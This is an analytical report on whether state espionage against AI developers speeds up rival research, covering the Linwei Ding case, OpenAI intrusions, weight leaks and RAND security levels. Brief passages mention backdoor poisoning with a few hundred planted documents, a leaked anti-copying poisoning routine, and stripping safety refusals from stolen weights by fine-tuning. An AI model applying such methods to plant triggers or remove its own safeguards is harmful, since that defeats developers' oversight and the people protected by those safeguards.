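# Whether state espionage against AI and virtual-reality developers could speed up rival research programmes

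## The claim that theft shortens research

State espionage is the covert acquisition of protected information by a government, or by others acting for it or for its benefit. Its targets include companies as well as armies and ministries, because a design or computer program that took one country years to develop may take another far less time to copy. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and virtual reality are among the newer targets, and officials and researchers disagree about how much a rival state gains by stealing from them. A theft may help a follower catch up with the leader. It may also change how fast developers advance the frontier, which is the highest level of capability any of them has reached at a given time. Writers on the subject often treat these two effects as one, although a follower can catch up completely without the frontier moving.

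Many states have spied to obtain technology. In December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two alleged Russian intelligence officers who had reportedly built a network of people with experience in Dutch science and technology. NPSA, the United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority, uses the case to warn companies. Most of the recent cases that have been disclosed concern China. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), which Andrew Lohn, the leader of a research team at Georgetown University, presented to a US congressional commission, describes the Titan Rain intrusions into the US government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Because undetected theft is not counted, the number of disclosed cases is a poor guide to how much each state steals.

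### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that theft saves a follower some time or money. NPSA makes this claim when it warns young technology companies that states could steal their work to "fast-track their capability in a given field". One of its examples is a Scottish maker of renewable-energy equipment. In 2011 thieves took several laptops from the company, two months after a senior Chinese official had brought a delegation of 60 people to visit it. Pictures that emerged some years afterwards showed a Chinese firm's wave-power device that looked almost the same. NPSA does not identify the thief. It says the Scottish company has since gone out of business and the Chinese device is still under development. If the laptops did carry the design to China, the theft spared someone the work of inventing it but did not quickly lead to a finished device.

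The strong form of this claim holds that theft lets a follower match or even pass the leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a finished AI model is a large file of numbers, and that an adversary who steals the file has matched the money, talent and decades of work behind it. He thought American laboratories' research methods were even more exposed than their models, and accused the laboratories of giving both away through lax security. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* similarly argues that stolen copies of models that companies use internally but have not released could help China reach lasting parity with the United States.

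Aschenbrenner attached conditions to his argument that people who repeat it tend to drop. He thought stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, would not help China much without the recipe for making it. The danger he described came from the theft of later systems, especially a model that could do AI research by itself. Even then, he thought theft alone would only bring China level with the United States. China might then win because it could build larger data centres faster and might take fewer precautions.

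### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a new model begins with research, in which engineers train many small models to find out which designs, data mixtures and settings work. Most of what they try fails. Other staff collect and clean enormous amounts of text, computer code and images, and commission worked solutions from specialists.

The main training run comes next. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers. A program feeds it a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and nudges every number in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of fragments, the numbers come to encode grammar, facts and ways of solving problems. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can mark, strengthening whatever led to high marks. The final numbers are the model weights.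 Together with the code to run them, they make up a working AI model.

Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. The parameter file contains neither the training data nor the record of failed experiments.

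Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the compute of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 600 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

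Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of the operations used to train GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored well above the original GPT-4 of two years earlier. A training method that needs less compute to reach a given level of capability has greater algorithmic efficiency. Spies may be able to steal such a method even if they cannot steal a data centre.

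Virtual-reality developers build headsets that fill the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, and software that tracks the head, eyes and hands closely enough to redraw the scene without visible delay. Their secrets are in their lenses, displays, sensors, custom chips, tracking code and prototypes not yet shown to the public. States have commercial reasons to want these. They also have military reasons, because the same components can be used in combat simulators, displays for soldiers and pilots, and controls for remote machines.

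### From stolen material to new research

Whatever the product, a theft shortens research only if spies obtain the useful part of the material and engineers then check it, because stolen files may be incomplete, out of date or rigged. Lohn mentions that code leaked from the AI company Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine for poisoning models meant to copy the company's product, and that as few as 250 planted documents can install a hidden trigger in a model.

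The receiver must also understand what it has obtained. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Economists call the ability to understand, check and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and it varies widely between countries. Lohn expects part of this obstacle to shrink, because companies that reorganise their work around AI are writing down know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and intruders can copy those records.

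The receiver then needs resources that the stolen files do not contain, such as chips, electricity, data, factories and staff. Finally, it has to build on what it has taken. A country that stops at a working copy has acquired a product but may be no better at research than before. The time saved is how long independent work would have taken, minus how long all these stages take. A receiver with weak engineering may save no time at all.

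How much a state gains from theft also depends on its aims. Lohn warns against assuming that China wants what American companies want. In his account, those companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, freely available models that are good enough for most uses. A state with that aim can benefit from theft even if its models remain well behind the most capable ones. Lohn still lists reasons for China to steal leading models, including their ability to find weaknesses in software.

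### One-off and lasting gains

A one-off gain moves the receiver to a higher level without changing its own speed of research, while a lasting gain is an increase in that speed that continues after the theft.

Suppose the leader and the follower both improve by one point a month, and the follower is 12 points behind. The follower's lag, the time it needs to reach the leader's current level, is 12 months. If it steals something worth six points, the lag immediately falls to six months and stays there, because both sides still improve by one point a month.

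Suppose instead that the theft brings no one-off gain but raises the follower's speed to 1.25 points a month. The lag is then nine months after one year, six after two years (the same as with the one-off gain), and zero after four. If the extra speed persists, the follower passes the leader and begins to advance the frontier itself. But speed gained by copying the leader's results would not last once the follower caught up, because there would be nothing left to copy.

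The weak claim requires only a one-off gain. To match the leader, a follower needs either a single jump as large as its whole lag or an increase in research speed that lasts for years. To pass the leader through its own research, it needs the lasting increase. A model that can do AI research is therefore very important to Aschenbrenner's argument, because stealing it would give the thief the equivalent of more researchers. Stealing an ordinary model would give the thief that model's capabilities but might do little to speed up its research.

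### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The time a theft can save depends on how far behind the follower is. In April 2026 Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones. The gap was similar over a longer period on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

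The most careful recent measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI. It gives Chinese and American models the same problems in software, science, mathematics and computer security, and combines the results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for each problem's difficulty. It can then identify which earlier American model performed at the same level. In May 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier on 11 December 2025. In computer security, GLM-5.2 matched a model released in February, four months before it.

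Kimi K3 appeared a week after that assessment and reopened the debate over the lag. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the lag had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. The lowest figure, a couple of weeks, comes from the headline of a Flanders-China report on an analysis by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

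Computer security results give the low figure little support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessment does not convert this difference into months, and results from one field cannot establish the overall lag. The evidence from the summer of 2026 best supports a lag of four to six months in general capability.

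Reports of near parity usually rest on a different measure, the gap in test scores. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These figures depend heavily on the test used. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8, an American model released earlier in 2026. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it, the same two models scored 41.7 and 60.7. When every strong model gets near full marks on a test, one model can be many months behind another and still score about the same.

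The lag may now be growing again. Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, did not release its next flagship model in November 2026 as planned. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed people familiar with the companies, who blame new American chip rules and better defences against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

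Sources disagree about how China came so close. A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. A short lag is consistent with both accounts, so it is not evidence of theft.

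The follower's lag limits how much time a theft can save. If Chinese developers would reach the level of a released American model within six months anyway, a stolen copy that takes three months to check and put to use saves them three months at most. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and a lead of that size would have made each theft far more valuable. Stealing an unreleased model can save more time, because it can be well ahead of anything on the market. The limit does not apply if a theft lastingly speeds up the follower's research, since the extra speed keeps adding to its progress after the original lag has closed.

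## What is known to have been taken from AI developers

The best-documented public case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. A January 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, describes files about the hardware and software on which Google trains and runs its models. There is no sign that he took model weights. Some of the files covered the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that Google designs for AI work, and Google's systems of graphics processing units, the chips that most other developers use. Others covered the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that carries data between machines at high speed.

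These things matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Engineers split the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, and slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, linking chips in this way can cut training time from years to perhaps weeks. The files could therefore have helped a company use its chips more efficiently, but would not have removed its need for them.

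Ding copied passages and screenshots from internal documents into his notes and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Prosecutors called 105 of them trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that in their closing argument they cited expert witnesses who thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on that process. The defence replied that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that patents had already made some of the contents public.

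### The Chinese companies

Ding made his first uploads in May 2022. That month he also had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up then working on data security. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. According to messages shown at the trial and reported by The Wire China, Yuan asked him in August to brief the company's engineers on Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential, but a person's knowledge was not once that person had left the job.

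By February 2023 the two men were planning to buy Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. American export rules had restricted sales of both chips to China since autumn 2022. The $5 million to $8 million they sought from investors would have bought a few hundred chips. They met three prominent Chinese investment firms, and none invested. One wanted a fuller technical explanation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible.

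Ding left Rongshu in April and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he incorporated in October 2023. It had two full-time employees and one part-time. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, took a 7 per cent stake. At MiraclePlus's November event in Beijing, Ding, who was still working for Google, presented a slide in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

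Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone or reopened them after uploading them. MiraclePlus may still have received some of Google's information. Ding's application to the programme included a video of a product that prosecutors alleged was really Google's, and computer logs showed that one of the programme's executives had watched it. A short demonstration would have revealed much less than the 14,000 pages.

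The judge found that Ding never used the stolen documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground, according to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Google's designs might also have been hard to use elsewhere. When Ding was looking for work in China, one employer worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well to other companies, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so closely.

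### The conviction and the missing link to the state

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The foreign government need not have ordered the theft or even known of it. Judge Vince Chhabria confirmed this before the trial when he refused to dismiss the charges, Courthouse News Service reported.

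The prosecution's evidence of such an intention came mostly from late 2023. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. He told the founder of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company, would invest 10 million yuan in his start-up, and would also provide computing power and project support if the founder took part in some form. His presentation named possible customers, including Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a research institute under China's industry ministry.

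Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and let the seven for theft stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, and the judge would not infer his intent at that time from his actions in September or later. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government. Chhabria wrote that by the end of 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

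The ruling makes the case a poor example of state espionage, although writers often use it as one. In January the US Department of Justice quoted an FBI official who called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but that conviction lasted less than seven months. A state can still gain from a theft it did not arrange. If Zhisuan had produced a working system and sold it to Sugon or Lingang, Chinese state bodies could have used Google's designs.

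On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the remaining ones.

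In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the finding that Ding never built anything from the files, but sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and denied that stolen trade secrets had contributed to the country's progress in AI, which it attributed to long-term basic research, sustained investment and open cooperation (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The evidence against Ding does not contradict the ministry, since nobody has traced any of his files to a Chinese model. But the denial covers all of Chinese AI, and the failure of one man's start-up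 is not enough to show that it is true.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz of the New York Times revealed this in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. According to his sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI.

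No state link has been shown, and no product is known to have come from the stolen discussions. Their value is hard to judge from outside. Such a forum can contain information that a finished model does not reveal, such as which experiments failed, but it can also consist largely of half-formed ideas. The incident alarmed Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, who wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries.

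The second incident is still before the courts. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Here too, no link to a state has been shown. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to its model weights. Executives' conversations could reveal plans, budgets and release dates, which might help a rival decide what to work on. It is not publicly known whether the device recorded anything useful or whether anyone else received any recordings.

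### Model weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone, state or private, stealing the weights of a frontier model, but the weights of less advanced models have leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak has a known connection to a state. Anyone who obtains a complete set of weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

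American accusations against Chinese AI developers now mostly concern distillation, which requires no access to a model's files. A list of thefts that includes distillation will therefore be much longer than one limited to stolen weights or documents.

### How often China-linked groups break in

The security company CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that groups linked to China accounted for over 58 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions at technology firms. The figure covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike knew about and attributed to a state. It excludes criminals and employees such as Ding, who already had access to what he copied. It also includes intrusions at the many technology firms that do not develop AI, and counts intrusions whether or not anything was taken.

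The figure is a share, so it can rise without any increase in Chinese activity, for instance if Russian groups turn to other targets. It also depends on analysts' attributions, which they make by comparing an intruder's tools, infrastructure and habits with those of known groups, and which can be wrong. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them, but it also has a view into its customers' networks that few others have. The figure is reasonable evidence that China-linked groups are the most active state-sponsored intruders that CrowdStrike sees at technology firms, but it does not measure how much AI research they have obtained.

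### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provides the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects its models' weights from theft. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
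|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

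SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. An agency that treats a laboratory as one target among many may give up if the defences are good, while one under orders to get a particular model can spend years recruiting staff, tampering with equipment and finding unknown flaws in software. RAND's researchers thought no developer could reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

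No leading laboratory appears to have published an independently checked rating on this scale, but some have disclosed their targets. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that the new measures did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers, which puts its target below SL5 and probably below SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations did not describe the company's security at the time. On this limited evidence, it would be unwise to assume that any laboratory could prevent a determined major state from stealing its weights.

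RAND's levels concern weights, so a high rating would not protect everything. Weights are so large that a developer can slow their removal by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take 32 days to copy. Ding's 14,000 pages, even at a megabyte each, would take less than four hours. Documents are also harder to lock away, since many employees need them for their work. Methods may therefore be easier to steal than models, as Aschenbrenner thought.

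### Thefts that nobody has detected

Google nearly missed Ding. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator, unaware that Ding was in China, questioned him by video call, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, The Wire China reports, and Google discovered this only after receiving a tip on 29 December about his activities in Beijing.

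He was an unusually conspicuous thief, who advertised Google's technology on stage under his own name while Google still employed him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An intelligence service would not need to find investors and could keep a stolen design inside a government laboratory. If careful thieves are harder to catch, the known cases will make theft look clumsier and less useful than it is.

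Detection can also stop a thief from using stolen files, and observers then blame the failure on the thief. FBI agents searched Ding's house in January 2024, about three months after he incorporated Zhisuan. Nobody can tell what the company would have achieved with the files in three years, although its trouble attracting investors suggests it would not have achieved much.

Victims and governments also choose what to disclose. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its 2023 intrusion, and the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. Senior Justice Department officials, by contrast, commented publicly on the charges against Ding. The public record therefore over-represents cases that prosecutors think they can win.

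The lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights is likewise only weak evidence that they are still safe, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such thefts become public. If three thefts had taken place, each with an independent one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If the chance of disclosure were four in five, that figure would be under 1 per cent. However, the possibility of hidden thefts is not evidence that any have occurred.

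## What a stolen copy of a trained model gives

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights, so estimates of what a thief would gain are based on how models work and how their owners use them. RAND researchers pointed out in 2024 that a thief could use the weights directly. However, the thief would not learn from them how to train such a model.

### Uses of the weights

The simplest use is to run the model. The receiver loads the weights onto its own chips, along with a program that applies them in the right order, and can then use the model without the owner's knowledge. The minimum number of chips depends on their memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with 2.8 terabytes of weights, the size of Kimi K3, needs at least 35 H100s, plus some memory for the text it is processing. That is far fewer than the few hundred chips Linwei Ding and Yuan Ye hoped to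 buy. Serving millions of people would take many more chips.

The receiver can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with cyberattacks, but a short round of further training can remove those refusals. Further training can also add specialised knowledge, for instance from military documents that the developer never had.

A thief can also use a stolen model to train other models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, often more than 100,000 of them. A customer normally sees only the token the model picked, but someone who holds the weights can see all the probabilities, which reveal much more about what the model has learned. They can also generate as many examples as their chips allow. The Cipher Brief's article describes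 a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would use a stolen unreleased model to teach smaller ones that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning skills from its own R1 model to smaller models in this way.

A copy can also do part of the receiver's AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. This is the use most likely to speed up a rival's research programme.

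### What the weights leave out

An engineer with the stolen file can see part of the model's design, including the number of layers and the size of each. The file does not record how the developers arrived at that design, which text they used for training and in what order, or which practice tasks they gave the model afterwards. Models can repeat some passages from their training data word for word, but these are a small part of that data.

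Someone who receives a stolen model can therefore keep training it but cannot easily make its successor. The owner's next model will come from new data, new experiments and often a new design, which the old weights do not contain. A separate RAND report treats "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, as a strategic asset in their own right.

Anthropic also seems to think that information about its research is worth protecting. In autumn 2026 it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up its work, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

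### The cost of training and the cost of running

Two standard approximations show how much computation a thief avoids. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens it is trained on. To process one token, the model multiplies each of those parameters by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N operations per token. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total.

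Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. N is the number of these active parameters, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a realistic example, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026). If the model has 100 billion active parameters, generating one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the compute used for training could instead generate 500 trillion tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that an AI worker generates ten million tokens a day, that is enough to run about 137,000 of them for a year.

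Adapting a stolen model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Training the same model on a further billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, six millionths of the number used in the original run.

A state that had enough compute for the training run could thus use it to run a very large amount of AI labour. This assumes that the state has the chips, and one with a hundredth of the compute would get a hundredth of the tokens. The figure of 500 trillion is also on the high side, because the approximation ignores the extra work of handling long texts and chips usually spend more time waiting for data when generating text than when training. The token count also doesn't measure how many of the tokens are useful.

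Stealing a trained model saves a modest amount of time on the training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would finish 10²⁶ operations in a little under four months. Most of the work a thief skips is the research before the run, which these formulas leave out.

### How much time a copy can save

A stolen model saves the receiver at most the time it would have taken after the theft to reach the same level by its own work, minus the time it needs to put the copy to use. If putting the copy to use takes longer than reaching that level independently, the theft saves no time.

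The table applies this to three imaginary thefts. It assumes that the receiver needs two months to get a copy working and trails released American models by five months, the middle of the range that the evidence from summer 2026 supports.

| What the thief takes | L (months) | A (months) | Most time saved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model, on the day of its release | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A public model, four months after its release | 1 | 2 | 0 |
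| An unreleased model, four months before its release | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The unreleased model saves the most time because the receiver would otherwise have needed the four months until its release plus the usual five. L also varies by field. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at turning browser flaws into working attacks, so a stolen copy might save China more time in hacking than in general tasks.

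A receiver with strong engineers can get a copy working sooner. Greenblatt (2025) made this point about China's AI industry in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. But strong engineers would also have reached the same level sooner without the theft, which shortens L, so a more capable receiver does not necessarily save more time.

The advantage also fades. When the receiver in the last row gets its copy working, the copy is seven months ahead of the receiver's own best model. Three months later it is only four months ahead, and nine months after the theft it has no advantage left. If the receiver has learned nothing from the copy that improves its own models, its lag is then the same as before the theft. Domestic competitors can end the advantage earlier. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counted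 at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models in June. A copy held by one of them would lose its advantage as soon as any other reached the same level.

### Stealing a model that can do AI research

The advantage might not fade if the stolen model could improve its successors. The Cipher Brief's article argues that internal models built to automate AI research could help Chinese developers create their next generation of models. The argument depends on how much today's models speed up research.

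After studying this question at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR's team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

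OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person. People still chose what to study, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November, which show that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of difficult coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A thief would therefore still need good researchers to direct the copy.

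Making researchers more productive does not speed up research by the same factor. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output under a standard economic model would be about 2.8 times the old level (the square root of eight). If AI writes longer code for the same job, the figure could be nearer two.

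Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is unchanged, multiplying labour by 2.8 multiplies research speed by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

A thief would gain less than that because its researchers already use AI. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's own models double its researchers' output, and a stolen model would raise it to 2.8 times what it would be without AI. The stolen model would then increase effective labour by a factor of 1.4 and speed up research by a factor of 1.4^0.55, or about 1.2. In the example of the unreleased model, the laboratory has seven months of its own work left when it starts running the copy. At the faster rate, that work takes a little under six months. The laboratory therefore learns to build such a model only about one month early, although it can use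 the copy's abilities seven months early.

Greenblatt expected that the first AIs able to speed up research labour tenfold would be poorly protected and easy for a determined state to steal. If a laboratory's own models still sped up that labour 2.8 times, a stolen copy of such an AI would roughly double the speed of the laboratory's research, cutting the remaining seven months of work to three and a half.

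Even this might not be a lasting gain. Without the theft, the laboratory would have built an equally good research model later, and its work would have sped up then. The theft makes that happen sooner, putting the laboratory a few months ahead of where it would have been, but the gap does not grow. It may still be valuable, because a few months can separate very different levels of capability when progress is fast.

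The gain would be much larger if the receiver could not have built such a model for years. That could happen if AI speeds up research in America but not in China. Suppose American developers make as much progress in one month as Chinese developers make in two. The time China would need to match the newest American model on its own then grows by one month every month, so each theft can save more time than the last. Repeated thefts could keep China close behind even if its own research never sped up.

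### The number of AI workers depends on compute

The main objection to treating a stolen model as a new workforce is that each copy needs chips to run on. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the number of AI workers an economy can deploy depends directly on its compute. It puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one, although its own chart gives the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one. Greenblatt also expected compute to matter most if both countries ended up with the same models, whether by research or by theft.

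Greenblatt's rule of thumb suggests that this objection gets stronger as models improve. While people do most of the research, a receiver short of chips can rely on its own scientists. If AI did all the research, both terms in the formula would depend on compute, and a laboratory with a tenth of the chips would have about a tenth of the research effort. Its progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, since ten times as many workers seldom finish a job ten times sooner, but it would still fall behind again after the theft.

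The receiver must also divide its chips between running AI researchers and running the experiments they design. OpenAI, which has far more compute than most developers, already says compute limits its progress and expects it to matter more as AI removes other obstacles. In August, the top tenth of users in its research organisation each used more than $7,000 of AI output a day at list prices. A laboratory that stole the model but had the chips for only a fraction of this use would get only part of the benefit.

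### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of weight theft is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In it, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 is the most advanced model of the fictional American company OpenBrain, and the theft gives the leading Chinese company a model that can do much of the work of AI research.

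*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains the assumptions behind this. China stays about six months behind OpenBrain's internal models until the theft, then narrows the gap considerably. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security from about the third to the fourth of RAND's five levels. OpenBrain cuts many of the fast internet connections to its data centres. This makes its next model much harder to copy, so even in the scenario China gets one model rather than a continuing supply.

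Dean based some of these forecasts on anonymous polls of professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry more about theft than others in the field. As of early December 2026, weeks before the date in the scenario, no such theft is publicly known.

The scenario's predicted six-month lag is close to the four to six months estimated for summer 2026, but that estimate compares released models, and the lag behind America's internal models is probably longer. Dean also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but *Red Lines* counts seven or more strong developers, which does not fit that prediction well.

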